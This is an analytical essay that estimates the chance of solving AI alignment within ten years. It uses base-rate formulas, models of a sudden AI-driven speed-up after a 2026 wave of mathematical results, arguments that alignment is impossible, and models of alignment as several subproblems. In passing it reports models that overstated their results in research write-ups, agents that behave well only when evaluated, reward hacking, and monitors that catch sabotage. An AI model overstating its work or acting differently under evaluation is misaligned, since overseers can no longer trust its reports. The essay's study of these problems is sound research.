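A typical result took about three hours of computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. At 1% a year, mathematicians would have needed six years to solve 5.9% of a list of conjectures. That comparison overstates the model's advantage if many of the 4,000 problems were obscure, because obscure problems were being solved faster even before the wave of solutions. For example, Quanta Magazine reports that 111 of Erdős's problems changed from open to solved on a public list between January 2024 and August 2025, though some had been solved years earlier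 and the list hadn't been updated.

Failure rates are more useful to a forecaster than a list of successes, but companies have published few of them. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Henry Wilton complained that OpenAI had not shared how it selected the problems or how often its attempts failed. When OpenAI announced ten earlier results in August, a writer at Understanding AI could only guess at the success rate, and put it at no more than 1% to 5% of the conjectures the model tried. Better data will come from Koucký and Rozhoň's *TCS500 benchmark*, which lists problems in theoretical computer science that were all open on January 1, 2026. It records the earliest public date for each solution, so anyone can draw a survival curve that includes the problems that remain unsolved.

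### Adding a break to a forecast

To allow for a break, a forecaster can describe two regimes. The old one keeps its start date and first-trial probability. The new one has a later start date and a higher first-trial probability, and the forecaster gives it a weight w, the chance that it has begun. If M, T and t describe the old regime as before, and M′ and T′ are the new regime's expected median wait and time already spent, then

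P(success within t) = (1 − w) · t/(M + T + t) + w · t/(M′ + T′ + t)

For alignment, M is 299 years, T is 26 and t is 10, so the old regime gives 3.0%. Suppose that the new regime, if there is one, starts at the end of 2026. T′ is then zero, and the earlier failures affect only the old regime. In the table, the last column has a break about as large as the one in mathematics:

| Chance that the break has begun | Threefold break (first-trial probability 1/100) | Tenfold break (1/30) | 75-fold break (1/4) |
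|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.6% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 25% | 4.5% | 8.6% | 21% |
| 50% | 6.1% | 14% | 40% |
| 100% | 9.2% | 26% | 77% |

Even a small chance of a large, sudden speed-up can account for most of a forecast. In late 2025, someone who gave an old conjecture a 1% chance a year of being solved could have added a 5% chance that mathematics was about to speed up as much as it did. Their forecast for the next year would then have been 3.6%, about three quarters of it from the possible speed-up. The Lindy rule can't be used for the period after the speed-up, because it makes success certain when there are no years of failure to count.

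The weight on a break should fall as years pass without a solution. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 25% chance that a 75-fold break has begun, and five years go by without a solution. The probability of that outcome was 38% under the new regime and 98% under the old one, so the weight should drop to 11%. With a tenfold break, it would drop only to 22%. A large break can therefore be ruled out sooner than a modest one, which can stay plausible for a long time.

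A forecaster who thinks no break has begun should still allow for a later one. If there is a 5% chance at the end of each year that a break begins and makes the yearly chance of a solution ten times higher, the forecast chance of a solution within ten years rises from 3.0% to 7.9%.

The 3.0% already accounts for ordinary breakthroughs, because many of the past problems behind the first-trial probability of 1/300 were solved by new methods. The second regime should therefore cover only larger or more sudden changes. A forecaster who has already counted AI labor as extra trials should also leave it out of the second regime to avoid counting it twice.

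Dating the start of a break is harder than the formula suggests, because a method can be available before anyone tries it. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi reports that after OpenAI announced its ten results in August, Alpöge gave the same problems to Claude Fable 5, without internet access, and had solutions to five within a day. Fable had already been publicly available for weeks. So the lack of a dramatic result in alignment so far is only weak evidence that current models couldn't produce one.

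### Does the break reach alignment?

The most direct reason to expect sudden progress in alignment is that AI systems already do much of the work in AI research. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The systems that solved the mathematical problems were general-purpose models, unlike AlphaFold, which was built for a single task. thezvi argues that the gains could spread through AI research even if they never reach fields where answers can't be verified, because so much of AI research produces measurable results. For example, a researcher can measure whether a change makes a program faster. Parts of alignment can also be measured, such as how often a model lies in a set of tests or how much sabotage a monitoring system catches.

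Machine-checked proof also gives alignment researchers a badly needed way to use work from a system they don't trust. Nobody has read the whole proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and its acceptance doesn't depend on whether Claude was honest while writing it. People have to trust the checking software and make sure that the formal statement matches what they meant. Checking the statement can be a small job. OpenAI's October result on the zeta function fills a 199-page paper, but its formal statement is only nine lines long, by Leech and colleagues' count. If someone could state formally in a few lines that a system will pursue what its operators intend, untrusted AI systems could search for a proof.

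Mathematicians have had a precise statement of the Riemann hypothesis since 1859. Nobody can yet write one for AI alignment, and much of the difficulty lies in finding the right statement.

Solutions can be hard to check even when the problems were chosen because a computer can check them. Epoch AI maintains a benchmark of unsolved mathematical problems, each with a program that tests proposed solutions. In July 2026 it dropped two problems after deciding that their programs would not recognize correct solutions reliably enough. For alignment, a faulty check would be worse than none, since an AI system that searches hard for a passing result may find a wrong answer that passes before it finds a solution.

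Studies in 2026 also found AI systems much weaker at open-ended research than at mathematics. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models overstated their results in their write-ups. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results.

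Epoch AI's experiment fits poorly with the argument that measurable work will speed up first, because the task had a measurable result. However, it lacked quick, inexpensive feedback. A model can test a step in a proof within seconds, but it needs a training run to find out whether a new method works. Much experimental work on alignment has a similar limitation. The overstated write-ups are a further problem, since Lean rejects an invalid proof however it is described, while a busy reviewer might accept a weak alignment result if the write-up exaggerates it.

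These studies covered very few tasks, though, and may date quickly. In August, Understanding AI guessed that AI's success rate on open conjectures was at most 5%, and AI had solved only 3 of the 50 problems in Epoch AI's benchmark. The Riemann hypothesis was solved three months later. Even some mathematicians who expected the change misjudged its timing by about a year. Xiaolei Wu, who works on group theory, wrote in Proofs and Prompts that he had expected such a day to arrive "maybe something like one year later". A forecaster who used tests from mid-2026 to rule out a similar jump in open-ended research would be relying heavily on a few results.

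The wave might also help alignment by freeing human mathematicians to work on it. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who teaches a course on alignment theory, wants his colleagues to press AI companies on figuring out alignment. But in *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical implications of the October results, although he expects useful ones eventually. One commenter in a forum discussion titled *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* doubted that anyone could feasibly direct newcomers to some of the more conceptual parts of alignment. Those may be the parts that lack a precise problem statement, and skilled problem-solvers won't help much until someone writes one.

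How much of this applies depends on the target. If the target is a method that keeps a fixed class of AI system within a maximum failure rate, researchers can measure progress, even if slowly and at some expense. A 25% chance that a tenfold break has begun seems defensible there, and it gives a ten-year forecast of 8.6%. The 75-fold break seems too large, because it came from a field where questions were precise and answers took almost no effort to check. For a theory of how to align superintelligence, which nobody could test in advance, a 10% chance of a threefold break is more reasonable. With the same 1/300 for the old regime, that raises the forecast only from 3.0% to 3.6%, and a forecaster who thinks the theory was always much harder than 1/300 implies should start lower.

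Both weights are judgments, and new evidence could change them quickly. If AI systems matched an unpublished human training method in a repeat of Epoch AI's experiment, the case for a break in experimental alignment work would be much stronger. Solving more conjectures would add little to that case.

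## Allowing for problems that cannot be solved

A break would make a solution more likely than the record suggests, but alignment may also be impossible to solve. Laplace's rule and Davidson's formula both assume that every problem gets solved eventually. A forecaster can drop this assumption by assigning some probability to alignment being impossible. If that probability was 20% in 2000, it should be about 21% at the end of 2026, and including it lowers the chance of a solution in the following ten years from 3.0% to 2.3%.

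### Why the standard rules expect success

Under Laplace's rule, the probability of m further failures after n failures is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). This falls towards zero as m grows, however large n is, so even after a million years of failure the rule implies that success is certain eventually. Davidson's formula has the same implication, however low the first-trial probability. This happens because both priors spread probability smoothly over p, the chance of success per trial, and so give zero probability to any single value, including p = 0.

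Mathematicians first met this difficulty with patterns that seem to have no exceptions. In 1847 Augustus De Morgan pointed out that after 100 examples of a pattern, Laplace's rule puts the odds at 1,000 to 101 against the next thousand all fitting it. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) illustrates the problem with the Goldbach conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Computers had confirmed the conjecture for every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸, yet Laplace's rule still makes an exception certain eventually. "Every attempt to solve alignment fails" is the same kind of pattern, with 26 examples so far, so the rule makes an eventual solution certain too.

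### Haldane's rule

In 1932 the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane gave half of the probability to the pattern holding without exception and spread the other half evenly over p, as Laplace had. If a problem is impossible, n failures in a row are certain. If it is solvable, Laplace's prior gives them a chance of 1/(n + 1). By Bayes' rule,

P(impossible | n failures) = ½ / (½ + ½ · 1/(n + 1)) = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

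The next trial succeeds only if the problem is solvable, which has probability 1/(n + 2), and the trial then works, which has probability 1/(n + 2) under Laplace's rule. The chance of success is therefore 1/(n + 2)². Haldane's printed formula contains an error that doubles this chance with this prior. Wagenmakers and colleagues show the error by setting the initial weight on the pattern to 100%, which should make an exception impossible but doesn't in Haldane's formula.

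For alignment, Haldane's rule gives a 96% chance that the problem is impossible. It gives a 1.0% chance of a solution in the next ten years, while Laplace's rule gives 27%. The 96% is far too high, because Haldane's rule uses Laplace's prior for solvable problems, and that prior gives them even odds of being solved in the first year.

### A mixture with a better first-trial probability

The remedy is to keep Haldane's mixture but replace Laplace's prior with a more realistic one. Let w be the initial weight on "impossible", and let S be the chance that the problem would still be open by now if it were solvable. The updated weight is

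w′ = w / (w + (1 − w) · S)

and the forecaster multiplies the usual forecast by 1 − w′. With one virtual success, S is (N − 1)/(N − 1 + n).

Davidson applied this to AGI with an initial weight of 20% on impossibility. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, S after 64 years is 299/363, or 82%, and the weight rises to 23%. With 1/10, S is 9/73, or 12%, and the weight rises to 67%. The table gives his results and the equivalent ones for alignment. The arrows show how allowing for impossibility changes the forecast.

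| First-trial probability | AGI impossible, judged at the end of 2020 | AGI by 2036 | Alignment impossible, judged at the end of 2026 | Alignment in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 21% | 1.5% → 1.2% | 20% | 1.0% → 0.8% |
| 1/300 | 23% | 4.2% → 3.2% | 21% | 3.0% → 2.3% |
| 1/100 | 29% | 8.9% → 6.3% | 24% | 7.4% → 5.6% |
| 1/20 | 52% | 16% → 7.7% | 37% | 18% → 11% |
| 1/10 | 67% | 18% → 5.9% | 49% | 22% → 11% |

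Failure to solve a problem multiplies the odds that it is impossible by 1/S, where S is the probability that a solvable problem would still be open. Someone who put the first-year chance of solving alignment at 1/10, if it is solvable, expected a solution within about nine years, so 26 years without one nearly quadruple the odds of impossibility. For someone who began at 1/300, the same 26 years raise the odds by only 9%, and it would take about 900 years of failure to raise the probability of impossibility from 20% to 50%.

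A higher first-trial probability can therefore lower the forecast. With an initial weight of 20% on impossibility, the ten-year forecast for alignment peaks at about 12% when the first-trial probability is about 1/15. At Laplace's value of 1/2, the weight on impossibility rises to 87% and the forecast drops to 3.5%.

Davidson finds it implausible that 64 years without AGI should be such strong evidence that it is impossible. He treats this as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20 and a weak reason to keep it below 1/100. The argument is weaker for alignment, because 26 years produce a smaller update. It also depends on having only two hypotheses. If the forecaster splits the 80% evenly between first-trial probabilities of 1/10 and 1/300, the weight on impossibility rises to 30% instead of 49%, because the failures are almost as likely if the problem is hard but solvable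 as if it is impossible.

Counting effort instead of years makes the update larger. If research effort grows 30% a year, the weight rises from 20% to 28% and the ten-year forecast falls from 12% to 8.6%.

These reductions may count the possibility that the problem is impossible twice. A first-trial probability of 1/300 implies about a 25% chance of success within a century. If that 25% already allowed for a one-in-five chance that the problem is impossible, the chance for a solvable problem is 31%, and the first-trial probability is about 1/221. The ten-year forecast is then 3.1%, almost exactly what it was without the adjustment. Davidson makes the same point about AGI. The adjustment is appropriate when the first-trial probability comes from a list of successes, but not when it comes from lists of goals that include impossible ones, as the Japanese surveys probably did.

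The possibility that a problem has no solution affects long-range forecasts more than short-range ones. At 1/300, the median further wait for alignment is 325 years if a solution must exist, and about 570 years if there is a 21% chance that none does. If that chance is above one half, there is no date by which a solution is more likely than not.

### Arguments that alignment is impossible

The choice of w should depend on the arguments for impossibility. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) considers whether people could stay safely in control of a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He illustrates four kinds of control with a self-driving car whose passenger says "Please stop the car!" A car under explicit control stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. One under implicit control waits until stopping is safe. One under aligned control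 infers that the passenger wants a restroom and finds a rest stop. One under delegated control needs no order, and might stop at a gym because it judges that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

Yampolskiy argues that none of these kinds of control gives people both safety and control. Explicit control fails on the order "Disobey!", because the car disobeys whether or not it follows the order. Delegated control puts the machine in charge. Implicit and aligned control trade safety against control without guaranteeing either.

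The "Disobey!" paradox proves only that no system can carry out every possible order. A loyal human assistant couldn't carry out that order either, and nobody would conclude that the assistant had bad aims. The rest of the argument describes trade-offs that may be real but don't amount to a proof. Yampolskiy's better point is that nobody has proved the control problem solvable, which is a good reason not to set w to zero.

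He also quotes an early reply from Yudkowsky, who objected that calling friendly AI impossible is a claim about "every possible mind design", a claim that one working design would refute.

A more precise argument uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about properties of what programs compute. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the theorem to alignment and gives an informal version of the proof. Suppose a verifier could examine any AI program and decide whether all its outputs are acceptable. Someone could write a program that runs the verifier on its own code, then produces an unacceptable output if the verifier approves it and only acceptable outputs if the verifier rejects it. The verifier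 would be wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

This theorem limits what anyone can decide about all programs, but a developer needs only one safe program and can choose one that is easy to check. Similarly, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it adds numbers correctly, but engineers still build reliable calculators. Melo and colleagues reach the same conclusion and propose building AI systems from parts with proven properties. In one of their designs, a filter checks each output and replaces any unacceptable one with one known to be acceptable. This works if the model always finishes its computation and someone can write the check, but writing the check requires specifying what people want, which is a large part of the alignment problem. Fox (2024) questions the use of the theorem, arguing that one can't in general use it to determine whether an arbitrary machine has a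 given trait.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that proving one finite system safe is not enough if the system can rewrite itself. He accepts that a verifier may certify a fixed system at one moment, but proves that no algorithm can tell in general whether the system will still be safe after its next rewrite. The proof applies Rice's theorem again, this time to the property of staying safe through a change. The same answer works here, since developers could build a system that accepts only changes that come with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita regards such restrictions as sacrifices of generality, speed or exactness. Those sacrifices may be large, but such a system is still possible.

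Approximate success may also be enough. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, concedes that developers can solve narrow alignment problems under restricted conditions, that worst-case results don't make every system hard to verify, and that many uses don't require perfect behavior. But he objects that rare failures add up. A system that fails on one task in a million will fail about a thousand times in a billion tasks, and a failure can spread if AI systems copy themselves or competition rewards bad behavior.

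How much this matters depends on the damage from each failure. People can tolerate a thousand rude replies, but perhaps not a single catastrophe. Yampolskiy holds that where extinction is possible "there is no such thing as partial safety". But if solving a safety problem means eliminating all risk, engineers have never solved bridge safety either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives Yampolskiy's worry some support, with a mathematical model in which catastrophe remains possible even when researchers can enforce strong guarantees. The paper acknowledges an optimistic reading, in which the result shows that such outcomes are possible but not that they are likely.

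The impossibility arguments therefore matter mostly for ambitious targets. Rice's theorem rules out a certification test that works for every possible AI program, so w is 100% for that target. A w of 50% seems reasonable for a guarantee that a self-improving superintelligence will stay safe in all conditions. This roughly halves the ten-year forecast, from 1.0% to 0.5% at a first-trial probability of 1/1000. None of the theorems applies directly to a method that keeps a fixed class of AI system within a maximum failure rate, so a w of 5% is probably enough. It lowers the forecast only from 3.0% to 2.8% at a first-trial probability of 1/300.

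### What the lack of an impossibility proof shows

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks that many algorithmic problems are either solvable within 100 years or provably impossible, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*. If he is right, the mixture formula leaves something out. It assumes that an impossible problem is certain to be still open, when someone might have proved it impossible by now. Let U be the chance that nobody would have done so:

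w′ = wU / (wU + (1 − w) · S)

If impossibility proofs arrive as slowly as solutions, U equals S, and years without either leave w unchanged. For alignment, U is probably close to 1, because nobody can prove that a goal is impossible before someone states it precisely. Bergal (2019) reports that Christiano thinks the failure to solve many AI safety problems so far is little evidence of how hard they are, which is consistent with a low first-trial probability.

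### How to score a problem that stays unsolved

A problem can stay unsolved forever for different reasons, and mathematics has examples of each. Ancient Greek geometers wanted to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a straightedge and compass. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that this is impossible. His proof resolves the question "Will anyone square the circle?" as NO and the question "Will anyone find out whether it is possible?" as YES. In survival analysis, the proof is a competing event, like a death from a different disease, because it ends the wait without a solution. A forecaster who instead censored the problem in 1882 would be assuming that someone might still have succeeded later.

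A forecaster predicting whether a working alignment method will be found should score a proof of impossibility as NO. Base rates need the same adjustment, because lists of mathematical problems often count a disproof as a solution. If a quarter of the solutions on a list are disproofs, a yearly solution rate of 1% falls to 0.75% when only positive answers count.

Some questions cannot be settled using the axioms that mathematicians normally use. In 1878 Georg Cantor proposed the continuum hypothesis, that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel showed by 1940 that the standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, cannot refute it, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that they cannot prove it either. Forecasts of a proof and of a refutation from those axioms should both resolve NO in 1963. Later years should not count as further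 failures, and trying to settle the hypothesis with new axioms should count as a new problem with its own start date.

Something similar could happen with alignment. Gumbau Mezquita uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that an AI system could be safe even if no one can prove it within a given formal framework. A forecast that someone will prove the system safe within that framework should then resolve NO, but a forecast that its failure rate will not exceed a set maximum could still resolve YES.

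Other problems have an answer that people may never reach. Chess is finite, so perfect play must lead to a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, and a large enough computation would show which. But chess has so many positions that perhaps nobody will ever finish that computation. In the reply that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky thought friendly AI was more likely to be solvable but not solved in time than to be impossible.

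No event marks this outcome, so a question with a deadline resolves NO at the deadline, and a data set should censor the problem when people stop working on it. Its probability belongs in S, with the solvable problems, not in w. Suppose that alignment research continues for another century and then stops. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and an initial w of 20%, there is a 19% chance that someone finds a solution, a 21% chance that none exists, and a 60% chance that one exists but nobody finds it. About three quarters of the chance of never getting a solution would come from research stopping before it found one that exists.

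## Combining forecasts for several subproblems

Alignment may be several problems rather than one. If it has five parts, each open for 26 years, the time-invariant Laplace rule gives a chance between 0.01% and 28% of solving all of them in the next ten years, depending on how the parts are related.

### All parts, any part, or parts in order

A problem is conjunctive if solving it requires solving every part. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) divides the development of trustworthy AI into specifying what a system should do, building it to do that, and verifying that it does. Alignment needs all three, because a system that perfectly follows the wrong specification is still misaligned. If the parts are independent, the forecaster multiplies their chances of success to get the chance of solving the whole problem.

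A problem is disjunctive if solving any one of its subproblems is enough. For example, developers might verify a model's aims by reading its internal workings, by proving things about its design, or by testing it far more thoroughly than they can today, and any one of these would be enough if it worked. To forecast a disjunctive problem, the forecaster multiplies together each subproblem's chance of staying unsolved and subtracts the product from 1.

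A problem is sequential if nobody can attempt one part until an earlier part is finished. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a sequential plan. Researchers would build AI agents that can do experimental alignment work, use them to make safety cases for each new generation of agents, and hand over the research once the agents outperform people at all of it. The paper argues that the plan could produce catastrophically misleading safety cases even if no agent tries to sabotage the work.

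Many problems require solving more than one part, but not all of them. According to the forum essay *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, alignment will probably resemble nuclear or air safety, where engineers add layers of precautions until the result is safe enough. Suppose five layers are possible, and each has an independent 28% chance of being ready within ten years. The chance of success is 0.17% if all five are needed, 14% if any three are enough, and 81% if one is enough.

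### Davidson's conjunctive and sequential models

Davidson considered a conjunctive model of AGI, in which several parts must all be finished, because AGI needs high ability in many domains at once. The model gives each part its own semi-informative prior with the same inputs and assumes the parts are independent. With two parts and a first-trial probability of 1/100 for each, the chance of finishing both in the first year is 1 in 10,000. The yearly chance then rises as it becomes more likely that one part is already finished, and later falls slowly as continued failure suggests that the remaining work is hard. Davidson finds this more natural than his basic model, since AGI seems to have been more likely to arrive in 1970 than in 1957.

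Splitting a problem into more parts lowers the total unless each part also gets easier. Davidson therefore kept the chance of AGI within the first 100 years at about 25%, which is what a first-trial probability of 1/300 implies for a single part. That requires roughly 1/100 for each of two parts, 1/30 for each of five and 1/17 for each of ten. The last column applies the same method to alignment:

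| Number of parts | AGI by 2036 | Alignment in the ten years after 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 5.4% | 2.9% |
| 100 | 6.9% | 1.7% |

With the total probability over 100 years fixed, splitting a problem into more parts moves probability from the early years to later ones. This raises the AGI forecast, which starts 64 years into the search. Alignment is a younger problem, and its yearly chance of being solved is lower in the two-part model than in the one-part model until about 2033, 33 years after the start, so splitting it lowers the forecast slightly.

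Fixing the chance over 500 years instead of 100 keeps the yearly chance low for longer, which can also reduce the AGI forecast. Combining this with 100 parts and a first-trial probability of 1/1000 gives almost no chance of AGI in the first century. Davidson thought it unreasonable to be confident of this but reasonable to give it some weight.

In his sequential model, researchers can complete at most one step per trial. Simulations showed the same pattern more strongly. With ten steps, the yearly chance of a solution stayed below that of the one-part model for about 50 years.

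The fact that alignment has parts is not in itself a reason to cut the 3.0%. The past projects behind the 1/300 also had parts, so that figure already allows for a typical amount of complexity.

### Why it matters how many parts are finished

The changes in the table are small because Davidson assumed only that at least one part was unfinished. Under that assumption, the 100-part version for alignment predicts that about 95 parts will be finished by the end of 2026. A forecaster who can see dozens of open parts therefore shouldn't use the 1.7%.

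The next table uses five parts, each with a first-trial probability of 1/33, which keeps the 100-year total at 25%. Only the forecaster's knowledge of what remains changes from row to row.

| Parts unfinished at the end of 2026 | Chance of finishing them all in ten years |
|---|---|
| Unknown, but at least one | 2.4% |
| 1 | 15% |
| 2 | 2.2% |
| 3 | 0.3% |
| 4 | 0.05% |
| 5 | 0.007% |

The 2.4% is an average over the other rows, and most of it comes from the possibility that only one or two parts remain. Learning that all five remain cuts the forecast by a factor of about 350. Davidson got a similar result for AGI using Laplace's first-trial probability of 1/2. The chance by 2036 was 20% with one part remaining, 4% with two and 0.03% with five. The drop was much smaller over a longer period, and the chance by 2120 was still 8% with five parts remaining.

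He left such figures out of his main forecast because they depend on controversial judgments about the state of AI research. Alignment forecasters face the same difficulty. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* puts the field at about 10% to 20% done, but a forecaster can't work out how many subproblems are left from a guess about the share of the work completed.

### Five unsolved parts, three assumptions

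Suppose the forecaster knows that five parts remain unsolved and that each has been open for 26 years. The time-invariant Laplace rule gives each part a 10/36 chance of being solved in the next decade.

| How the parts are related | All five needed | Any one enough |
|---|---|---|
| One breakthrough would solve them all | 28% | 28% |
| Independent | 0.17% | 80% |
| One unknown rate, shared by all five | 0.01% | 28% |

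If one breakthrough would solve all five subproblems, the forecast is the same as for a single problem, 28%. If the subproblems are independent, the forecast for solving all five is (10/36)⁵, or 0.17%.

In the last row, all five parts have the same hazard rate λ, but nobody knows what it is. Five parts with 26 years of failure each make 130 years of evidence about that one rate. This lowers the chance for any single part from 10/36 to 10/140, or 7.1%. To get the chance of solving all five, the forecaster averages over the possible rates:

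130 ∫₀^∞ (1 − e^(−10λ))⁵ e^(−130λ) dλ = 13! 5!/18! = 1/8,568

This is lower than the figure for independent parts because the extra evidence of difficulty reduces the chance of joint success more than the shared rate increases it. The extra evidence makes joint success 890 times less likely. Parts that tend to succeed together are usually more likely to all succeed, and here sharing a rate makes joint success 63 times more likely than it would be for five independent parts with a 7.1% chance each, which would all succeed only once in about 538,000 cases.

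Whether the forecast is higher for independent parts or for parts with a shared rate depends on how firmly the forecaster holds the initial guess about the rate. The rule adds one virtual success for each unknown rate, so the independent parts get five in total and the parts with a shared rate get only one. If the shared rate also gets five, the forecast is 0.8%, which is higher than for independent parts.

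If solving any one of the five parts would be enough, a shared rate again gives 28%, because five parts together have five times as many past failures and future attempts as one part.

Real subproblems of alignment probably don't fit any of the rows exactly. They differ in difficulty, but the same people work on them with the same tools. The wave of mathematical results in 2026 also showed that one technology can solve many unrelated problems within months. The chance of a common breakthrough deserves the most thought because it has the largest effect on the forecast. Even a 10% chance that one breakthrough would solve all five parts adds 2.8 percentage points, many times the 0.17% from independent solutions.

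### How many parts does alignment have?

Researchers have published lists of open problems for a decade. Amodei and colleagues named five in 2016 and sorted them by cause. Designers may write down the wrong objective, which leads to harmful side effects or to reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. They may have a good objective that is impractical to check often, a problem called scalable oversight. Or the system may learn badly from a good objective, by exploring dangerously or failing in conditions unlike its training.

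Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, revised that list into four problems: what they called alignment, robustness to rare events and attackers, monitoring, and the safety of the wider setting in which people use AI. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) split four similar areas into 12 problems. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, found 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions, each about the size of a graduate thesis. The list Casper and Mindermann wrote up in July 2026 has four areas with 13 subdivisions.

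The last column shows what happens if a forecaster treats every item as a necessary, independent part that has been open for 26 years:

| List | Parts | Chance of solving all in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | 5 | 1 in 605 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | 4 | 1 in 168 |
| *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, 2022 | 12 | 1 in 4.7 million |
| Anwar and colleagues, 2024 | 18 | 1 in 10 billion |
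| Casper and Mindermann, 2026 | 13 | 1 in 17 million |

The number of subproblems mostly reflects how finely someone chose to divide the subject, and alignment did not become 28,000 times harder between 2021 and 2022.

The lists also cover more than alignment. Casper and Mindermann made societal resilience a separate area in 2026 because growing numbers of incidents showed that prevention was not enough. Preparing for failures is useful, but it isn't necessary for finding a method that keeps a fixed class of AI system within a maximum failure rate. The lists also differ on whether every item is necessary. Hendrycks and colleagues say that safety requires research on all four of their problems. Anwar and colleagues say only that assuring safety and alignment would be "highly difficult" without overcoming their challenges, which allows for a solution that avoids some of them.

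### Which parts are finished?

None of the five problems from 2016 has a generally accepted solution. Ten years later, reward hacking was still the subject of a long survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (September 2026) lists scalable oversight as an urgent need and describes detecting agents that behave well only during evaluation as a largely unsolved problem. There has still been progress. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, though not by enough to match the higher stakes, and that robustness to attackers remains unsolved.

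Safe exploration has no heading of its own in the 2021 and 2024 lists. This is probably because language models learn mostly from text, while the robots people had in mind in 2016 would have learned by trial and error. A forecaster should therefore treat the problem as censored rather than solved.

The best candidates for solved subproblems come from a different list, Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* compares that list with what people have since learned about language models. Most of the concerns remain, but a few no longer apply to such models. One no longer applies because language models understand human values. Another was that an AI might think in concepts with no human equivalent, which is less of a worry for a model that learned its concepts from human writing. Both concerns went away largely as a by-product of making models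 more capable, so their disappearance is weak evidence about how fast alignment researchers will solve the rest.

Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately listed only unsolved problems, so tracking the problems on an older list is a better way to find successes. If all five problems from 2016 are still open after ten years, the time-invariant rule gives a 50% chance of solving all five in the next ten years if one breakthrough would solve them together, 3.1% if they are independent, and 0.4% if they share a rate.

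### What a solved part says about the rest

If the parts are independent, a forecaster learns nothing about the others when one is solved. Davidson shows how strong this assumption is with an extreme example in which AGI has 1,000 parts and researchers have finished 997. His model still treats each of the last three as a problem that researchers have failed to solve since 1956, and puts the chance of AGI by 2036 below 1%. Most people would expect researchers with that record to finish the last three fairly soon.

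If the parts share a rate, solving some of them raises the estimated chance of solving the others. Suppose researchers had solved two of the five parts of alignment after 13 years each. The estimated chance of solving each remaining part in the next decade would rise from 7.1% to 24%, and the chance of solving all the remaining parts from 0.01% to 2.5%. If the parts were independent, the chance of solving all the remaining ones would rise from 0.17% to 2.1%, but only because there would be fewer of them.

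Early successes deserve less weight than this, though, if researchers solved the easiest parts first.

### Errors in multiplying

A forecaster can make almost any project look hopeless by dividing it into enough stages. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives Yudkowsky's explanation that people avoid probabilities near 100%, so each extra stage lowers the product. They also forget that if a project reaches a late stage, its success so far is a reason to raise the estimates for the stages that remain. For example, by late March 2016, prediction markets gave Donald Trump about a 75% chance of the Republican nomination, which implied something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention. Those numbers would have sounded overconfident a few months earlier. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky adds that people often overlook other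 ways to reach a stage, so some of the listed steps may not be necessary.

jefftk, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replies to Yudkowsky's use of his estimate for cryonics as a bad example, but agrees that people can misuse the method. The multiplication itself is correct if each probability assumes that the earlier stages succeeded. Refusing to multiply has its own risks, since people judging by intuition tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen, according to work by Daniel Kahneman that Farnam Street quotes. Davidson's habit of fixing the 100-year total before choosing the number of parts is a good safeguard against both errors.

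*disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite mistake. If ten routes to a solution each have a 10% chance of working, there is a 65% chance that at least one works, but only if the routes are independent. If all ten rely on the same doubtful assumption, the chance could be close to 10%.

Overlapping parts cause a similar problem. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that preventing reward hacking depends on advances in robustness and monitoring, so a forecaster who multiplies separate chances of solving all three counts some of the same work twice. Under the 26-year rule, each duplicate divides the forecast by 3.6. The evidence that parts are finished can overlap too. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that research by AI agents may contain correlations that are hard to spot, in which case one hidden error could make several parts look solved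 at once.

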